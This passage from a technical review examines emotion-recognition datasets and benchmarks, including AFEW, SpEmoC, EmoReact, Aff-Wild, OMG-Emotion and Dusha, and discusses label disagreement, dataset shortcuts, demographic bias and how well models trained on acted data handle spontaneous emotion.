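Random guessing would score about 14%. The organisers' baseline, a deliberately simple model, scored 27.6% in 2013, 40.5% in 2016 and 41.1% in 2017 and 2018.

Much of the early rise in the table could have come from changes to the corpus rather than better models. The baseline measured texture patterns on the face and passed them to a standard classifier. Using video alone, it scored 22.8% on the test set in 2013. By 2016, a model of the same type scored 40.5% (Dhall, Goecke and colleagues, 2016, *EmotiW 2016*). This gain of 17.7 points almost equals the winners' gain of 18.0 points over those years. The organisers had changed the face tracking and some classifier settings, but they had also doubled the training set, and the labels became cleaner in 2014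 (Dhall, Goecke and colleagues, 2017, *From Individual to Group-Level Emotion Recognition*).

After 2017 the gains were small. The best score rose from 60.3% to 62.8% in two years, which is about 16 more correct answers on 653 test clips. *Exploring Emotion Features and Fusion Strategies for Audio-Video Emotion Recognition* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 runner-up, which scored 62.5%, two clips behind the best result. With 653 clips, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the top teams means little. Teams could also submit several versions of a model and keep the best. *Temporal Multimodal Fusion for Video Emotion Classification in the Wild* (2017) describes at least six submissions from one team.

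People found the task difficult too. Gehrig and Ekenel, in *Why is Facial Expression Analysis in the Wild Challenging?*, asked five people to label the 396 validation clips from 2013 without sound. The table compares their average accuracy with that of the organisers' video-only baseline on the same clips.

| Label | Baseline | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 44% | 68% |
| Disgust | 20% | 17% |
| Fear | 15% | 50% |
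| Happiness | 44% | 79% |
| Neutral | 35% | 66% |
| Sadness | 20% | 58% |
| Surprise | 10% | 53% |
| All clips | 27% | 57% |

Agreement between the five people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53. They found some expressions too subtle or ambiguous without knowing the story. In other clips, the camera cut to a different person, or one face showed several emotions. One character looks sad, then angry, then disgusted within one short line, and the official label is "sad". The choice between anger and disgust sometimes seemed arbitrary to them.

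The official labels are part of the problem. Gehrig and Ekenel write that one person labelled each clip, while the 2013 challenge paper lists two annotators, who may have divided the clips between them. By 2016 the organisers used three. On clips where at least four of Gehrig and Ekenel's five viewers agreed, the official label matched the viewers' choice 77% of the time overall, but only half the time for disgust. A model that always chose the same label as those viewers would have scored 77% on these clips.

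Some of the mismatch comes from the missing sound. *Temporal Multimodal Fusion* puts the accuracy of the best human annotators above 70%. It also reports that adding newly labelled training data raised validation accuracy by less than one point, possibly because the new labels reflected different judgements from AFEW's.

Disgust, the emotion people agreed on least, also had the fewest examples. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (Albanie and Vedaldi, 2016) reports that 75 of the 1,292 labelled images in the later version of SFEW show disgust, while 256 show happiness. With sound added, the 2013 baseline correctly identified none of the disgusted or sad test clips and only 3% of the surprised ones, but 81% of the neutral ones.

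The slow progress is therefore weak evidence that machines are bad at reading faces, because a perfect score would require a model to repeat judgements that other people dispute. The results also don't show how well these models handle spontaneous emotion. In 2016 the organisers added reality television to the test set, including *Geordie Shore* and *Gourmet Farmer Afloat*, because they assumed its expressions would be more spontaneous. They kept it out of the training data. A year later they added the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, which is acted. But the challenge papers give only one accuracy figure for the whole test set. Separate scores for film and reality television would have shown whether models trained on film lost accuracy on people who were not playing a role.

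Meanwhile, the organisers were adding other tasks. The 2018 challenge included videos of 91 students, aged 19 to 27, recorded while they watched a five-minute online lesson. The film task was still running in 2019 but had ended by 2020. *Do I Have Your Attention* (2023) cites the 2020 challenge by a title that lists its tasks as driver gaze, group emotion, student engagement and physiological signals.

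### What film adds to the signal

One difference between emotions in AFEW has little to do with facial expression. Gehrig and Ekenel counted how many clips in the 2013 training and validation sets show a face from the front. Adding the two sets together gives these shares:

| Label | Clips | Face seen from the front |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 118 | 63% |
| Happiness | 127 | 60% |
| Disgust | 90 | 52% |
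| Surprise | 104 | 47% |
| Fear | 104 | 46% |
| Anger | 117 | 35% |
| Sadness | 116 | 32% |

Anger and sadness account for 38% of the clips with a turned face but only 21% of those with a frontal face. A model could therefore raise its score by treating a turned head as a sign of either emotion. Gehrig and Ekenel found that their models did recognise angry and sad clips somewhat better when the face was turned, although overall accuracy was higher for frontal faces. There were exceptions, and some of the groups had only about twenty clips. The pattern may not be specific to film, because sad people also look away in ordinary life. But directors decide where a character stands and which way the camera points, and webcam video of someone looking at a screen would show quite different head positions.

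Gehrig and Ekenel also tested whether training required film clips. A model trained on 4,761 labelled images from Google scored 29.8% on the film test set, compared with 25.6% for the same kind of model trained on AFEW. The gain came mainly from happiness, where accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, and from neutral clips. Accuracy fell for sadness, surprise, fear and anger. They suspected that the AFEW model suffered because it was trained on every frame of a clip, including those where the face did not show the labelled emotion. Clips that cut to another person add to this problem.

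Gehrig and Ekenel's viewers identified emotions in film clips with 57% accuracy, compared with an average of 87% for trained observers in a study that Eroglu Erdem and colleagues cite, so film acting may not make emotions unusually easy to read. Screen actors can rely on the plot to explain a slight change of expression, but a silent clip of a few seconds removes that context. Film expressions may therefore be clear to an audience without being exaggerated. Their strength can be measured directly. In *The PIFE dataset for analysis of perceived intensity*, Tiuleneva, Castano and Niewiadomski (2024) had five people rate the intensity of each of about 400 film videos. Showing whether film expressions are stronger than everyday ones would require rating ordinary conversations on the same scale.

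Other effects are plausible, most clearly that of music, but the EmotiW papers do not test them. The clips keep the film's soundtrack, and composers often write music to tell the audience what to feel. *EmoNets* (2015) reports that a model using only sound recognised the emotion in 34.2% of AFEW 4 validation clips, compared with 27.4% for one using only images of the mouth. Voices surely explain part of this result, but tense music could help a model recognise fear without any information from the person. Testing the same model with the music removed would measure how much the music helps.

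Genre could have a similar effect. Eight of the 75 films in AFEW 3.0 are Harry Potter films, and the 2016 list adds about twenty horror films, including three from the *Grudge* series. If most fear clips come from horror films, dark scenes and screams will accompany the fear label. Keeping each film in one part of the corpus does not remove this cue, because different horror films share it. Eroglu Erdem and colleagues chose genres to obtain enough examples of every emotion, so genre and label are probably linked in their corpus too.

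Casting can link emotions to groups of people. Suppose that women play 70 of the 100 frightened characters in a hypothetical corpus but only 43% of all characters. A model could then lower its training error by giving women's faces a higher fear score, and would tend to miss fear in men. This would be stereotypical bias, an association between a group and a label, and adding more women or men in the same kinds of roles would not remove it. AFEW records gender, so researchers could count the labels for men and women, but the EmotiW papers publish neither those counts nor accuracy by gender. AFEW does not record ethnicity, so someone would have to add that information first. It is reasonable to suspect that AFEW's films contain stereotyped roles, but any effect on its models has not been measured.

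### Larger film and television corpora

Later teams used the same approach on a larger scale. The BAUM-2 team used face tracking instead of subtitles to find clips in 122 films and television series, 97 of them in English. The 1,047 clips they kept for annotation show 286 people aged 5 to 73. They discarded expressions that were hard to recognise, including confusion and thought. DFEW, from 2020, has about 16,000 clips from more than 1,500 films. MELD and CAER are two widely used television corpora. MELD has about 13,000 utterances from the sitcom *Friends*, and CAER has 13,201 clips from 79 shows. Nearly half the utterances in MELD are neutral, while fear and disgust each make up less than 3%.

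Bano, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *SpEmoC*, tried to correct this imbalance with 30,000 clips from 3,100 English-language films and series. They started with 306,544 segments of speech and selected clips in several steps:

1. One model estimated the emotion of the words and another that of the voice. The team combined their outputs into a provisional label and used agreement between the two to filter out doubtful clips.
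2. The team removed most clips that either model considered even slightly neutral, keeping a small portion of them for balance. It also required a visible face in at least 90% of the frames.
3. At least three trained annotators labelled each of the remaining 50,000 clips without seeing the models' answers. The team discarded ambiguous clips and kept about 30,000.

The resulting categories are more even than MELD's but still not balanced. Disgust is the largest, with 6,795 clips, and sadness the smallest, with 2,281. Annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.62), though two models had removed most of the subtle cases beforehand.

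To see how well models trained on the corpus would work on other material, Bano and colleagues trained models on one corpus and tested them on another. These scores are for a model called EMOE. The average F1 weights all seven categories equally.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average F1 | Fear F1 | Disgust F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpEmoC | SpEmoC | 72.2 | 68.6 | 71.5 |
| SpEmoC | MELD | 30.0 | 6.1 | 12.4 |
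| MELD | MELD | 38.2 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| SpEmoC | CAER | 19.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| CAER | CAER | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Bano and colleagues emphasise that training on SpEmoC helps with rare emotions. It does for disgust, and on CAER the SpEmoC model beats the one trained on CAER itself. On MELD it is no better at fear and worse on average. The larger drop is in the SpEmoC model's own score, which falls from 72.2 on SpEmoC to 30.0 or less on the other two corpora, even though all three consist of screen performances. The 72.2 was measured on clips that had passed the same filters as the training data, and those filters favoured clips whose words and voice clearly expressed the same emotion.

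Removing neutral speech can also make a model worse at recognizing it. Bano and colleagues trained another model, MulT, on each corpus and tested it on MELD's neutral utterances. Its F1 was 74.1 after training on MELD and 26.3 after training on SpEmoC, probably because a model trained almost entirely on emotional speech too often labels ordinary remarks as emotional. For a call centre, where most sentences are presumably routine, this could be a worse fault than missing an occasional case of disgust. Pretraining EMOE on SpEmoC and then training it on MELD avoided the problem and raised its F1 for fear from 6.1 to 16.3, so SpEmoC can be useful for pretraining.

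The 3,100 sources surely include many more performers than AFEW, but Bano and colleagues do not report accuracy by age, gender or ethnicity. They estimated these attributes with a model, checked them by hand and warn that make-up and roles can distort the estimates. They also say that no actor appears in both training and test data, but the method they describe splits the data only by film and series, so an actor who made two unrelated films could be in both.

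A larger and more even collection can stop a model from ignoring rare emotions and reduces the influence of any one actor, but it cannot remove a habit that most films share. If directors commonly give frightened roles to women, or cut to a close-up when someone cries, adding more films only adds more examples of the same pattern. Balancing the seven emotions does not change the ratio of men to women within each emotion.

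Television also shows people who are not acting. Albanie and Vedaldi built the FaceValue corpus from 102 episodes of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants open boxes to find out which cash prizes they can no longer win. Losing a small prize is good news and losing a large one is bad news, so the researchers could label 2,118 reactions from the state of the game, without asking anyone to name an emotion. Human viewers who saw only the faces could tell good news from bad 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because the labels are based only on the game, a contestant's smile at bad luck would still be labeled as a reaction to bad news.

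## Reaction videos and the children-only EmoReact corpus from 2016

A reaction video shows a person responding to something as it happens, most often another video that they are watching for the first time. Researchers published two corpora built from such recordings, EmoReact in 2016 and Aff-Wild in 2017. EmoReact has 1,102 short clips of children aged 4 to 14, while Aff-Wild has 298 longer videos and is not limited to children. The expressions in both are unscripted, but the people filmed knew that an audience would see their faces.

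### What a reaction video records

Reaction videos seemed to offer natural behaviour without a laboratory or film actors. Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* that earlier recordings of natural behaviour often centred on a single task, such as one that causes pain. In a reaction video, the viewer has no script or assigned emotion. Lighting and backgrounds vary between videos, and a keyword search finds hundreds of examples.

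Most of these expressions are induced rather than spontaneous, and they may be partly performed. People who film their own reactions know they are on camera and often pick a stimulus they expect to affect them. They or an editor then choose which recordings to publish. A video of someone watching a film trailer with a blank face is dull, so strong reactions are probably overrepresented even if nobody exaggerates.

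People in reaction videos are also usually responding to a screen rather than to someone who can answer back, so the videos contain little of the anger or embarrassment that arises between two people.

In a reaction video, the stimulus can reveal the emotion label. *EEV* (2020) describes a corpus made from reaction videos in which the viewer's face appears on top of the video they are watching. A facial-expression model labelled the viewers' faces, and the researchers attached those labels to the videos that had provoked the reactions. Anger was most closely linked to trailers, sports and gameplay, and least to singers, pop music and concerts. Amusement was linked to comedy and rarely to horror. These links were useful for EEV, which was built to study how videos affect people, but they give a model a shortcut in a corpus meant for reading faces and voices. If the viewer's microphone picks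 up a trailer, a model can learn from the trailer's soundtrack even when the picture is cropped to the face, much as a model trained on AFEW could learn from film music.

### Sixty-three children from *Kids React*

EmoReact's clips come from *Kids React*, a YouTube series in which children watch a video or try something unfamiliar and then talk about it. In *EmoReact*, Nojavanasghari, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2016) argued that research on adults had served children badly. They had social robots and tutoring software in mind. Children move around more than adults, so they more often cover their faces or turn away from the camera. There were also few public corpora of children with emotion labels, so most researchers studied adults.

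This is a good reason to record children, but it mostly concerns how they behave in front of a camera and does not show that a child's smile or frown looks different from an adult's. To find out how much worse an adult-trained model performs on children, researchers have to test one, as Hallmen and colleagues did on EmoReact in 2026.

*Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body* (2023) reports 63 children, or about 17 clips per child. If their ages were spread evenly, there would be about six children for each year of age. The corpus is large enough to train a model on children in general, but six children per year is very few for testing whether the model works as well on four-year-olds as on fourteen-year-olds.

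Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each emotion from 1 (absent) to 4 (intense). The researchers describe 17 "emotional states", but two of these are neutral and valence. The other 15 are Ekman's six basic emotions and nine that the field calls complex, including curiosity, uncertainty and frustration. A clip can have several labels, such as both curiosity and uncertainty.

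Other researchers use a shorter list of valence and eight emotions: curiosity, uncertainty, excitement, happiness, surprise, disgust, fear and frustration. The list omits anger and sadness, so a model trained on these labels cannot label a child as sad, which would be a serious gap in a tutoring program. Fear, frustration and disgust have few examples, presumably because a cheerful entertainment series seldom produces them.

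The standard split has 432 clips for training, 303 for validation and 367 for testing. *Deep Net Features for Complex Emotion Recognition* (Nagarajan and Oruganti, 2018) combined the first two parts for training and used only sound. Most of its features came from networks that other teams had trained for different purposes. The table gives the best result for each kind of input, next to the original baseline.

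| Input | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline, sound and video | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Standard acoustic measurements | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Network trained to transcribe speech | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Network trained to classify everyday sounds | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Network trained to identify speakers | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Speaker network plus acoustic measurements | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The baseline had an AUC of 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nagarajan and Oruganti raised the AUC to 0.74, a moderate improvement.

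Their F1 scores look much better but are probably misleading. They hardly change from row to row, although the AUC shows that some inputs were far more useful than others. A model can get a high F1 without recognising anything. If 10% of clips show fear and a model always answers "no fear", its F1 is 0.95 for the clips without fear and 0 for those with it, which gives an average of 0.85 when weighted by the number of clips. Nagarajan and Oruganti do not say how they averaged their scores, so this may not be the explanation, but the AUC is the safer figure to compare.

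The researchers had expected the words to help, since curious children ask questions. The speech-transcription network did worst, and they concluded that children express complex emotions mainly through gestures and sounds. But the network had been trained on speech from adults or from children reading aloud, so it may have handled excited children talking freely poorly. A test with accurate transcripts would show which explanation is right.

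The successful speaker network was originally built to tell people apart, and children on a series often appear in more than one episode. Nagarajan and Oruganti do not say whether any children appear in both the training and test data. If some do, their familiar voices could have raised the score.

### The same format with older people

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), a team that included EmoReact co-creator Louis-Philippe Morency, published *ElderReact*, a corpus of older people's reactions. They gave a similar reason for creating it, that most research had dealt with young and middle-aged adults and, to a lesser extent, children. They added that ageing changes the shape and appearance of the face. A model trained only on young faces might mistake permanent lines between the eyebrows for a frown.

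ElderReact has 1,323 clips of 46 people, 26 women and 20 men. It has more clips than EmoReact but fewer people, so its average of 29 clips per person is even higher. Its labels cover valence and the six basic emotions, including anger and sadness, which are absent from EmoReact's shorter list.

According to the project's data repository, published by the GitHub user Mayer123, three Mechanical Turk workers rated each emotion from 1 to 4. The researchers counted any rating of 2 or more as "present" and took the majority answer. A clip with anger ratings of 2, 2 and 1 is therefore labeled angry, while a clip with ratings of 4, 1 and 1 is not, even though its average is higher (2 versus 1.7). The labels record whether most workers saw at least a trace of the emotion, so they omit a strong emotion that only one worker noticed.

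The baseline models used measurements of gaze, head position, the face and the voice. For each measurement, the researchers calculated the average and standard deviation over the whole clip. These values can show that someone's head moved a lot but not when it moved, and a smile followed by a frown produces the same values as a frown followed by a smile.

The two corpora come closer than most to separating age from situation, since both show people reacting to something for an online audience, and both teams used Mechanical Turk workers and a four-point scale. If a model trained on the children's clips loses accuracy on the older people's, age is a more plausible cause than it would be for a model trained on IEMOCAP's studio dialogues. But their lists of emotions share only happiness, surprise, disgust and fear, and the children and older people may not have watched the same videos. A joke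 that delights a ten-year-old may puzzle a seventy-year-old, and their faces would then differ because of what they felt, not because of how age affects expression. Showing both groups the same stimuli and asking them how they felt would help distinguish these possibilities.

*ERIT Lightweight Multimodal Dataset for Elderly Emotion Recognition and Multimodal Fusion Evaluation* (2024) took still frames and transcripts from ElderReact's videos to test large models that accept both images and text. Frames and text take less computation to process than video, and the new dataset makes it easier to include older people in such tests. But it adds no new people, so results on ERIT and ElderReact are not independent evidence about how well models work on older people.

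### Aff-Wild and the search for "reaction"

The videos in *Aff-Wild* came from YouTube searches for the word "reaction" (Zafeiriou, Kollias and colleagues, 2017). They show people watching a plot twist or the trailer of an eagerly awaited film, tasting something hot or disgusting, falling for a practical joke, receiving a gift or riding a roller coaster. The range of situations is wider than in EmoReact, and a person who falls for a practical joke may not know about the camera until afterwards. The 298 videos last more than 30 hours in total, or about six minutes each, so they can show an emotion building up and fading.

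The corpus has 200 people, 130 of them male (65%). Zafeiriou and colleagues report 106 male and 48 female participants in the training part (69% male), and 24 and 22 in the test part (52%). These add up to 200, so nobody appears in both parts. The nearly balanced test is useful because a model that learned mainly from men and failed on women would score lower on it than on a test that was 69% male. The challenge paper reports only overall scores, so it does not show whether the imbalance led to unequal errors for men and women.

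Six to eight computer scientists who worked on face analysis annotated the videos. They watched a video once, then used a joystick to rate either valence or arousal while it played again. The organisers calculated how closely the annotators agreed and how closely each rating followed the movements of the face. Two further experts then chose two to four ratings per video, and the average of these became the label.

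This procedure removes careless annotators but also honest disagreement. If five people see polite amusement and one sees discomfort behind the smile, the procedure will likely drop the sixth person's rating. Favouring ratings that follow facial movement makes the labels easier for a video model to reproduce, but it makes ratings based on the voice or the situation less likely to be kept.

The labels lean towards positive valence and high arousal, as one would expect from reactions to trailers, gifts and pranks. Zafeiriou and colleagues acknowledged this skew and hoped to correct it. A model trained on these videos gets few examples of people who are bored, tired or quietly unhappy, states that are common among pupils and office workers.

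A 2017 competition used Aff-Wild. The organisers' baseline started from a network trained on FaceValue, the game-show corpus, and had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.15 for valence and 0.10 for arousal. The winning team reached 0.40 and 0.28. The organisers' own later model, which accounted for changes in the face over time, reached 0.57 and 0.43. Reacting faces were hard to read even for models trained on the same kind of video.

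According to *Aff-Wild2* (2018), the team again searched mainly for "reaction" and other words for emotions when it added videos to the first version of the corpus. By the time of *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition* (2020), the enlarged corpus had 545 videos and was the basis of a new competition. The added videos showed more people and rooms, but many of those people were presumably still reacting to something on camera.

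### The criticism of 2018

Barros, Churamani and colleagues at the University of Hamburg reviewed these corpora when they introduced their own in *The OMG-Emotion Behavior Dataset* (2018). They objected mainly to labels for isolated moments, which leave out the context of an expression.

IEMOCAP's annotators had context because they followed whole dialogues, but Barros and colleagues called the dataset heavily limited because it was recorded indoors and the actors' instructions restricted the emotions they could express. They described EmoReact as highly biased towards the way children express emotions and said it lacked context. They noted that the EmotiW challenge takes its clips from films and gives each a single label with little context. They acknowledged that Aff-Wild's annotators followed each video continuously, but thought the dataset had too few annotators and that people reacting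 to something on a screen reveal little through language.

Their comparison table contains several errors, which later readers could easily copy.

| Corpus | According to Barros and colleagues | According to the corpus's own papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 6,000 samples, 5 annotators | 10,039 turns, 3 annotators per turn |
| EmoReact | 1,102 clips, 17 emotions | 1,102 clips, 15 emotions plus neutral and valence |
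| Aff-Wild | 400 videos, 1 annotator | 298 videos, 6 to 8 annotators |
| EmotiW (2017) | 1,809 clips, 3 annotators | 1,809 clips, 3 annotators |

The IEMOCAP figure may come from the subset of about 5,500 turns that many researchers use. The mistake about Aff-Wild matters more, because Barros and colleagues based one of their objections on it. Aff-Wild had more annotators than their own corpus, although Aff-Wild's final labels use only some of the ratings.

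Their other objections do not depend on these counts, but they vary in strength. The indoor setting limits a video model, because the footage has no changing light or busy backgrounds, but it matters much less for a speech model. The near-absence of fear and disgust confirms that the instructions narrowed the range of emotions. Barros and colleagues did not mention that IEMOCAP has only ten speakers, or that all of them perform the same three plays. These two limitations probably affect more published results than the indoor setting does.

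EmoReact includes only children because its creators wanted to help developers build systems for children. That narrow scope is not a defect, but it becomes misleading when people use the corpus to answer broader questions. *Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body*, for instance, ran its experiments on EmoReact, although adults wear masks too and may gesture quite differently. *Spatiotemporal multimodal emotion recognition using Temporal video sequences and pose features* describes EmoReact's clips as spontaneous and calls the corpus a large benchmark suited to emotion research in general, but at the average clip length it reports, 4.86 seconds, the whole corpus lasts only about an hour and a half.

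A developer can use EmoReact beyond its design even when the product is for children. Pupils using classroom software would be the right age, but they would be doing sums, listening to a teacher or whispering to a neighbour, with no producer hoping for a funny response. For such a product, EmoReact reduces demographic bias (the skew in who appears) but not scenario bias. Some criticism of IEMOCAP likewise applies to its later use rather than its design, since its designers called it only semi-natural and later researchers used its scores as evidence about emotion recognition in general.

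### Monologues and auditions: OMG-Emotion

Barros and colleagues tried to combine context with varied recording conditions. Their corpus, OMG-Emotion (short for One-Minute Gradual Emotion), has 567 YouTube videos in which one person speaks at some length. They built it as follows:

1. They picked YouTube channels that collect recorded monologues and acting auditions.
2. A program found the stretches of speech and cut them into utterances of 1 to 10 seconds. It discarded utterances with several speakers or no recognisable words.
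3. Another program compared the faces, so that consecutive utterances by the same person stayed together. A sequence had to last more than 15 seconds and contain at least three utterances.
4. About five Mechanical Turk workers per video went through the utterances in order. For each one, they rated valence and arousal and chose one of Ekman's six emotions or neutral. They could look back at earlier utterances but could not change their answers.

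The result has clear advantages over the reaction corpora. The annotators knew what the speaker had just said, and a model can learn from words, voice and face together. The videos come from many channels and rooms, and they surely include more speakers than IEMOCAP's ten, although Barros and colleagues do not report the speakers' number, ages or genders.

But people who audition are acting. They have usually learned a text, which determines the emotions they express at least as firmly as IEMOCAP's instructions did. IEMOCAP's actors had a partner who could interrupt them, but people auditioning have no partner and a strong reason to make every feeling visible, since a casting director is judging them. Barros and colleagues knew they were collecting acted monologues and hoped these would contain both neutral passages and strong emotions. Auditions did get the recordings out of the studio,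 but they were a step back from reaction videos, which had at least attempted to avoid acting.

It also had a shortage of rare emotions, so avoiding IEMOCAP's particular instructions was not enough to fill the gaps they had left. Most utterances were neutral, and Barros and colleagues planned to look for more fear, disgust and surprise.

The paper also gives two utterance counts for its own corpus, 2,400 in the comparison table and 7,371 in the detailed description. The proposed test uses only 178 of the 567 videos, 118 for training and 60 for testing. At the reported average of 13 utterances per video, these would contain about 2,300 utterances, so the smaller count probably describes this subset. The paper does not say whether the same speakers or texts appear in both the training and test sets. Actors often choose well-known speeches for auditions, and if two of them perform the same one,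 a text model could memorize it, just as it can memorize IEMOCAP's plays.

The first models did poorly. The best F1 for the seven categories was 0.39, from a model given only the transcript. The best concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.23 for valence, from a face model, and 0.15 for arousal. A speech network pretrained on the acted corpus RAVDESS scored 0.10 for valence and 0.08 for arousal, while a simpler speech model scored 0.21 and 0.15. Acted speech apparently did not prepare the network well even for other acted speech, though the two models differ in more than their training data.

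We can learn little from these scores about the value of context, which was the reason for building the corpus. The annotators had the face, the voice, the words and everything the speaker had said before. Each baseline model received only one of these sources, and the text model processed every utterance separately. Running the same model with and without the preceding utterances would show how much the context contributes.

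## Tests of acted training data on spontaneous emotion

Emotion-recognition models usually do worse on spontaneous emotion than on acted emotion. In two of the largest tests, one of voices and one of faces, the difference was about 25 points. Training the models on spontaneous recordings would probably not remove all of it, because people also find spontaneous emotion harder to recognise.

To measure how much acted training lowers performance on spontaneous emotion, researchers have to train one model on acted clips and another on spontaneous clips, then test both on the same spontaneous clips. The result can be very different from the drop in one model's score between an acted test and a spontaneous one. In the experiments by Bano and colleagues, a model trained on SpEmoC scored 42 points lower on MELD than on SpEmoC, but training it on MELD instead would have raised its MELD score by only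 8 points.

### Actors and callers in early speech research

Work on call centres gave researchers an early reason to worry about acted speech. In 2003, Batliner and colleagues considered an automatic telephone system meant to notice when a customer was irritated and transfer the call to a human. In published results, models could tell emotions apart fairly reliably from pitch, loudness and rhythm, but most of those results came from experienced actors speaking controlled material in a laboratory. The group compared acted speech, speech read aloud, and speech from people using a simulated dialogue system.

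Around that time, the few teams working with realistic speech reported considerably lower recognition rates. They also rarely found the intense, unmistakable emotions typical of acted corpora. A model that learns anger from shouting actors is trained on few examples that resemble a slightly impatient customer.

In *Comparing Feature Sets for Acted and Spontaneous Speech*, Vogt and André started with more than 1,000 measurements of pitch, energy and the sound spectrum, and used a program to select the most informative ones. The selections for acted and realistic emotions differed significantly. A model trained on actors could therefore rely on measurements that are less informative for other speakers, even if it has learned them well.

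### Speech models tested across corpora

Many of the high scores in speech emotion recognition still come from tests on actors' speech. In *Hierarchical Network with Decoupled Knowledge Distillation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 79.1% accuracy on four emotions, but they trained and tested on a random split of the actors' improvised turns in IEMOCAP.

In *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Palotti, Narula and colleagues compared acted clips with clips from outside the laboratory. The acted clips came from RAVDESS and from CREMA-D, which has 91 actors. The others came from Aff-Wild2 and from CMU-MOSEI, which has more than 65 hours of YouTube videos with over 1,000 speakers. Every model gave a yes or no for each of Ekman's six emotions, so the labels stayed the same.

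The last column below is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the yes-or-no outputs follow the labels. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Weighted F1 | Unweighted F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | Acted | 77.7 | 56.9 | 0.17 |
| In the wild | Acted | 76.1 | 54.6 | 0.15 |
| Acted | In the wild | 89.9 | 54.9 | 0.11 |
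| In the wild | In the wild | 89.7 | 54.6 | 0.11 |

The model trained on acted speech did no worse than the other model on the in-the-wild test. This surprised Palotti and colleagues, who had expected the more varied speakers and recording conditions in the other model's training data to help. But neither model worked well. The model trained on actors reached an MCC of only 0.17 on acted speech, so its performance had little room to fall on in-the-wild speech. The weighted F1 of about 90 mostly reflects correct "no" answers. Both in-the-wild MCC figures also have wide margins of error, at about ±0.11.

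Some of the in-the-wild clips were probably impossible to classify from sound, however good the training data. The original annotators had watched the videos, but the models received only the audio. When Palotti and colleagues listened to a sample of 32 Aff-Wild2 clips, they discarded 14 because of problems such as loud music, video-game noise or several people talking at once.

The rule for turning ratings into labels mattered more than the choice between acted and in-the-wild training. CMU-MOSEI's annotators rated each emotion from 0 to 3, and researchers commonly count any average above zero as "present". Palotti and colleagues raised the threshold, so that a faint trace noticed by two of the three annotators no longer counted. The higher threshold improved the weighted F1 of models trained only on CMU-MOSEI by an average of 7 points, while switching between acted and in-the-wild training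 changed weighted F1 by less than 2 points.

Palotti and colleagues removed clips with none of the six emotions, so their results do not show how often a model trained on actors would label ordinary, neutral speech as angry.

Dusha is a Russian corpus of about 350 hours, with plenty of neutral speech. Kondratenko, Sokolov and colleagues built it from two sources, described in *Large Raw Emotional Dataset with Aggregation Mechanism* (2022). For the acted part, 2,068 amateur speakers recorded short texts at home with a requested emotion. The texts came from things people had said to a virtual assistant. The other part comes from 6,240 podcasts, which a program cut into segments of about five seconds. Both parts are in Russian, and annotators labelled both by listening without a transcript, using the same set of labels.

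Kondratenko and colleagues trained one simple model on both parts together and tested it on each.

| | Acted part | Podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips | 164,387 | 90,462 |
| Neutral | 65% | 90% |
| Positive | 9% | 7% |
| Sad | 14% | 1% |
| Angry | 10% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Average recall | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Average F1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

(The paper appears to swap the usual names of the first two scores. The table assigns them in the way that fits the numbers.)

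Accuracy is higher on the podcasts, mainly because so many of the clips are neutral, but average F1 is 23 points lower. Part of that drop could occur simply because emotions such as anger are rarer in the podcasts. For example, a model might correctly label 60% of angry clips and wrongly label 2% of all other clips as angry. If 100 of 1,000 clips are angry, it correctly labels 60 and adds 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67. If only 20 are angry, it correctly labels 12 and adds about 20 false alarms, so F1 drops to 0.47 even though its error rates are unchanged.

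Average recall, which does not depend on how common each emotion is, also falls by 23 points, so the model misses more of the emotion in podcasts. Poor recording quality cannot explain this, because the podcasts generally sounded better than the home recordings. The emotions in the podcasts may be subtler, and the training data contained few podcast examples of sadness or anger.

The model had trained on podcasts as well as acted clips, so this is not a transfer test. A model trained only on the acted clips might do even worse. Training one would be straightforward because the corpus is public and already has separate training and test sets.

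### Posed and induced faces

Researchers who study faces often use "spontaneous" for expressions that people make while watching an emotional film or recalling a memory. These expressions are induced, and they are usually filmed in a laboratory with a plain background. Researchers can learn little from them about behaviour at work or at home, but can compare them fairly cleanly with posed faces.

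Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested eight products on 937 videos. About half came from the BU-4DFE database, whose participants posed each of Ekman's six emotions on request. The rest came from the UT Dallas database, whose participants watched scenes from films and television. Fourteen people labelled every video and were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the best product, Emotient's FACET, and 48% for the worst. The human labellers could also answer "no/other emotion", while the products had to choose one of the six, so the comparison if anything favoured the products.

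Those averages combine posed and induced clips. In a larger test by Krumhuber et al., FACET scored 68% on the posed clips in BU-4DFE and 58% on the induced clips in UT Dallas. That 10-point gap probably understates how much harder the induced faces are to classify. In Dupré and colleagues' sample, 42% of the UT Dallas clips showed happiness, compared with 17% of the BU-4DFE clips. Always answering "happiness" would therefore score 25 points higher on the induced clips than on the posed ones, and happiness is also the emotion FACET recognises best.

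In the larger test, which used 3,812 clips from 14 databases, FACET correctly identified 70.3% of posed expressions and 44.5% of induced ones. Results varied widely among databases of each kind, as the selection in the table shows. Higher numbers in the last column mean more head movement.

| Database | How people produced the expressions | FACET accuracy | Head movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFES | Posed | 97% | 5.1 |
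| CK | Posed | 97% | 5.3 |
| BU-4DFE | Posed | 68% | 4.5 |
| UT Dallas | Induced | 58% | 5.7 |
| GEMEP | Acted | 34% | 29.5 |
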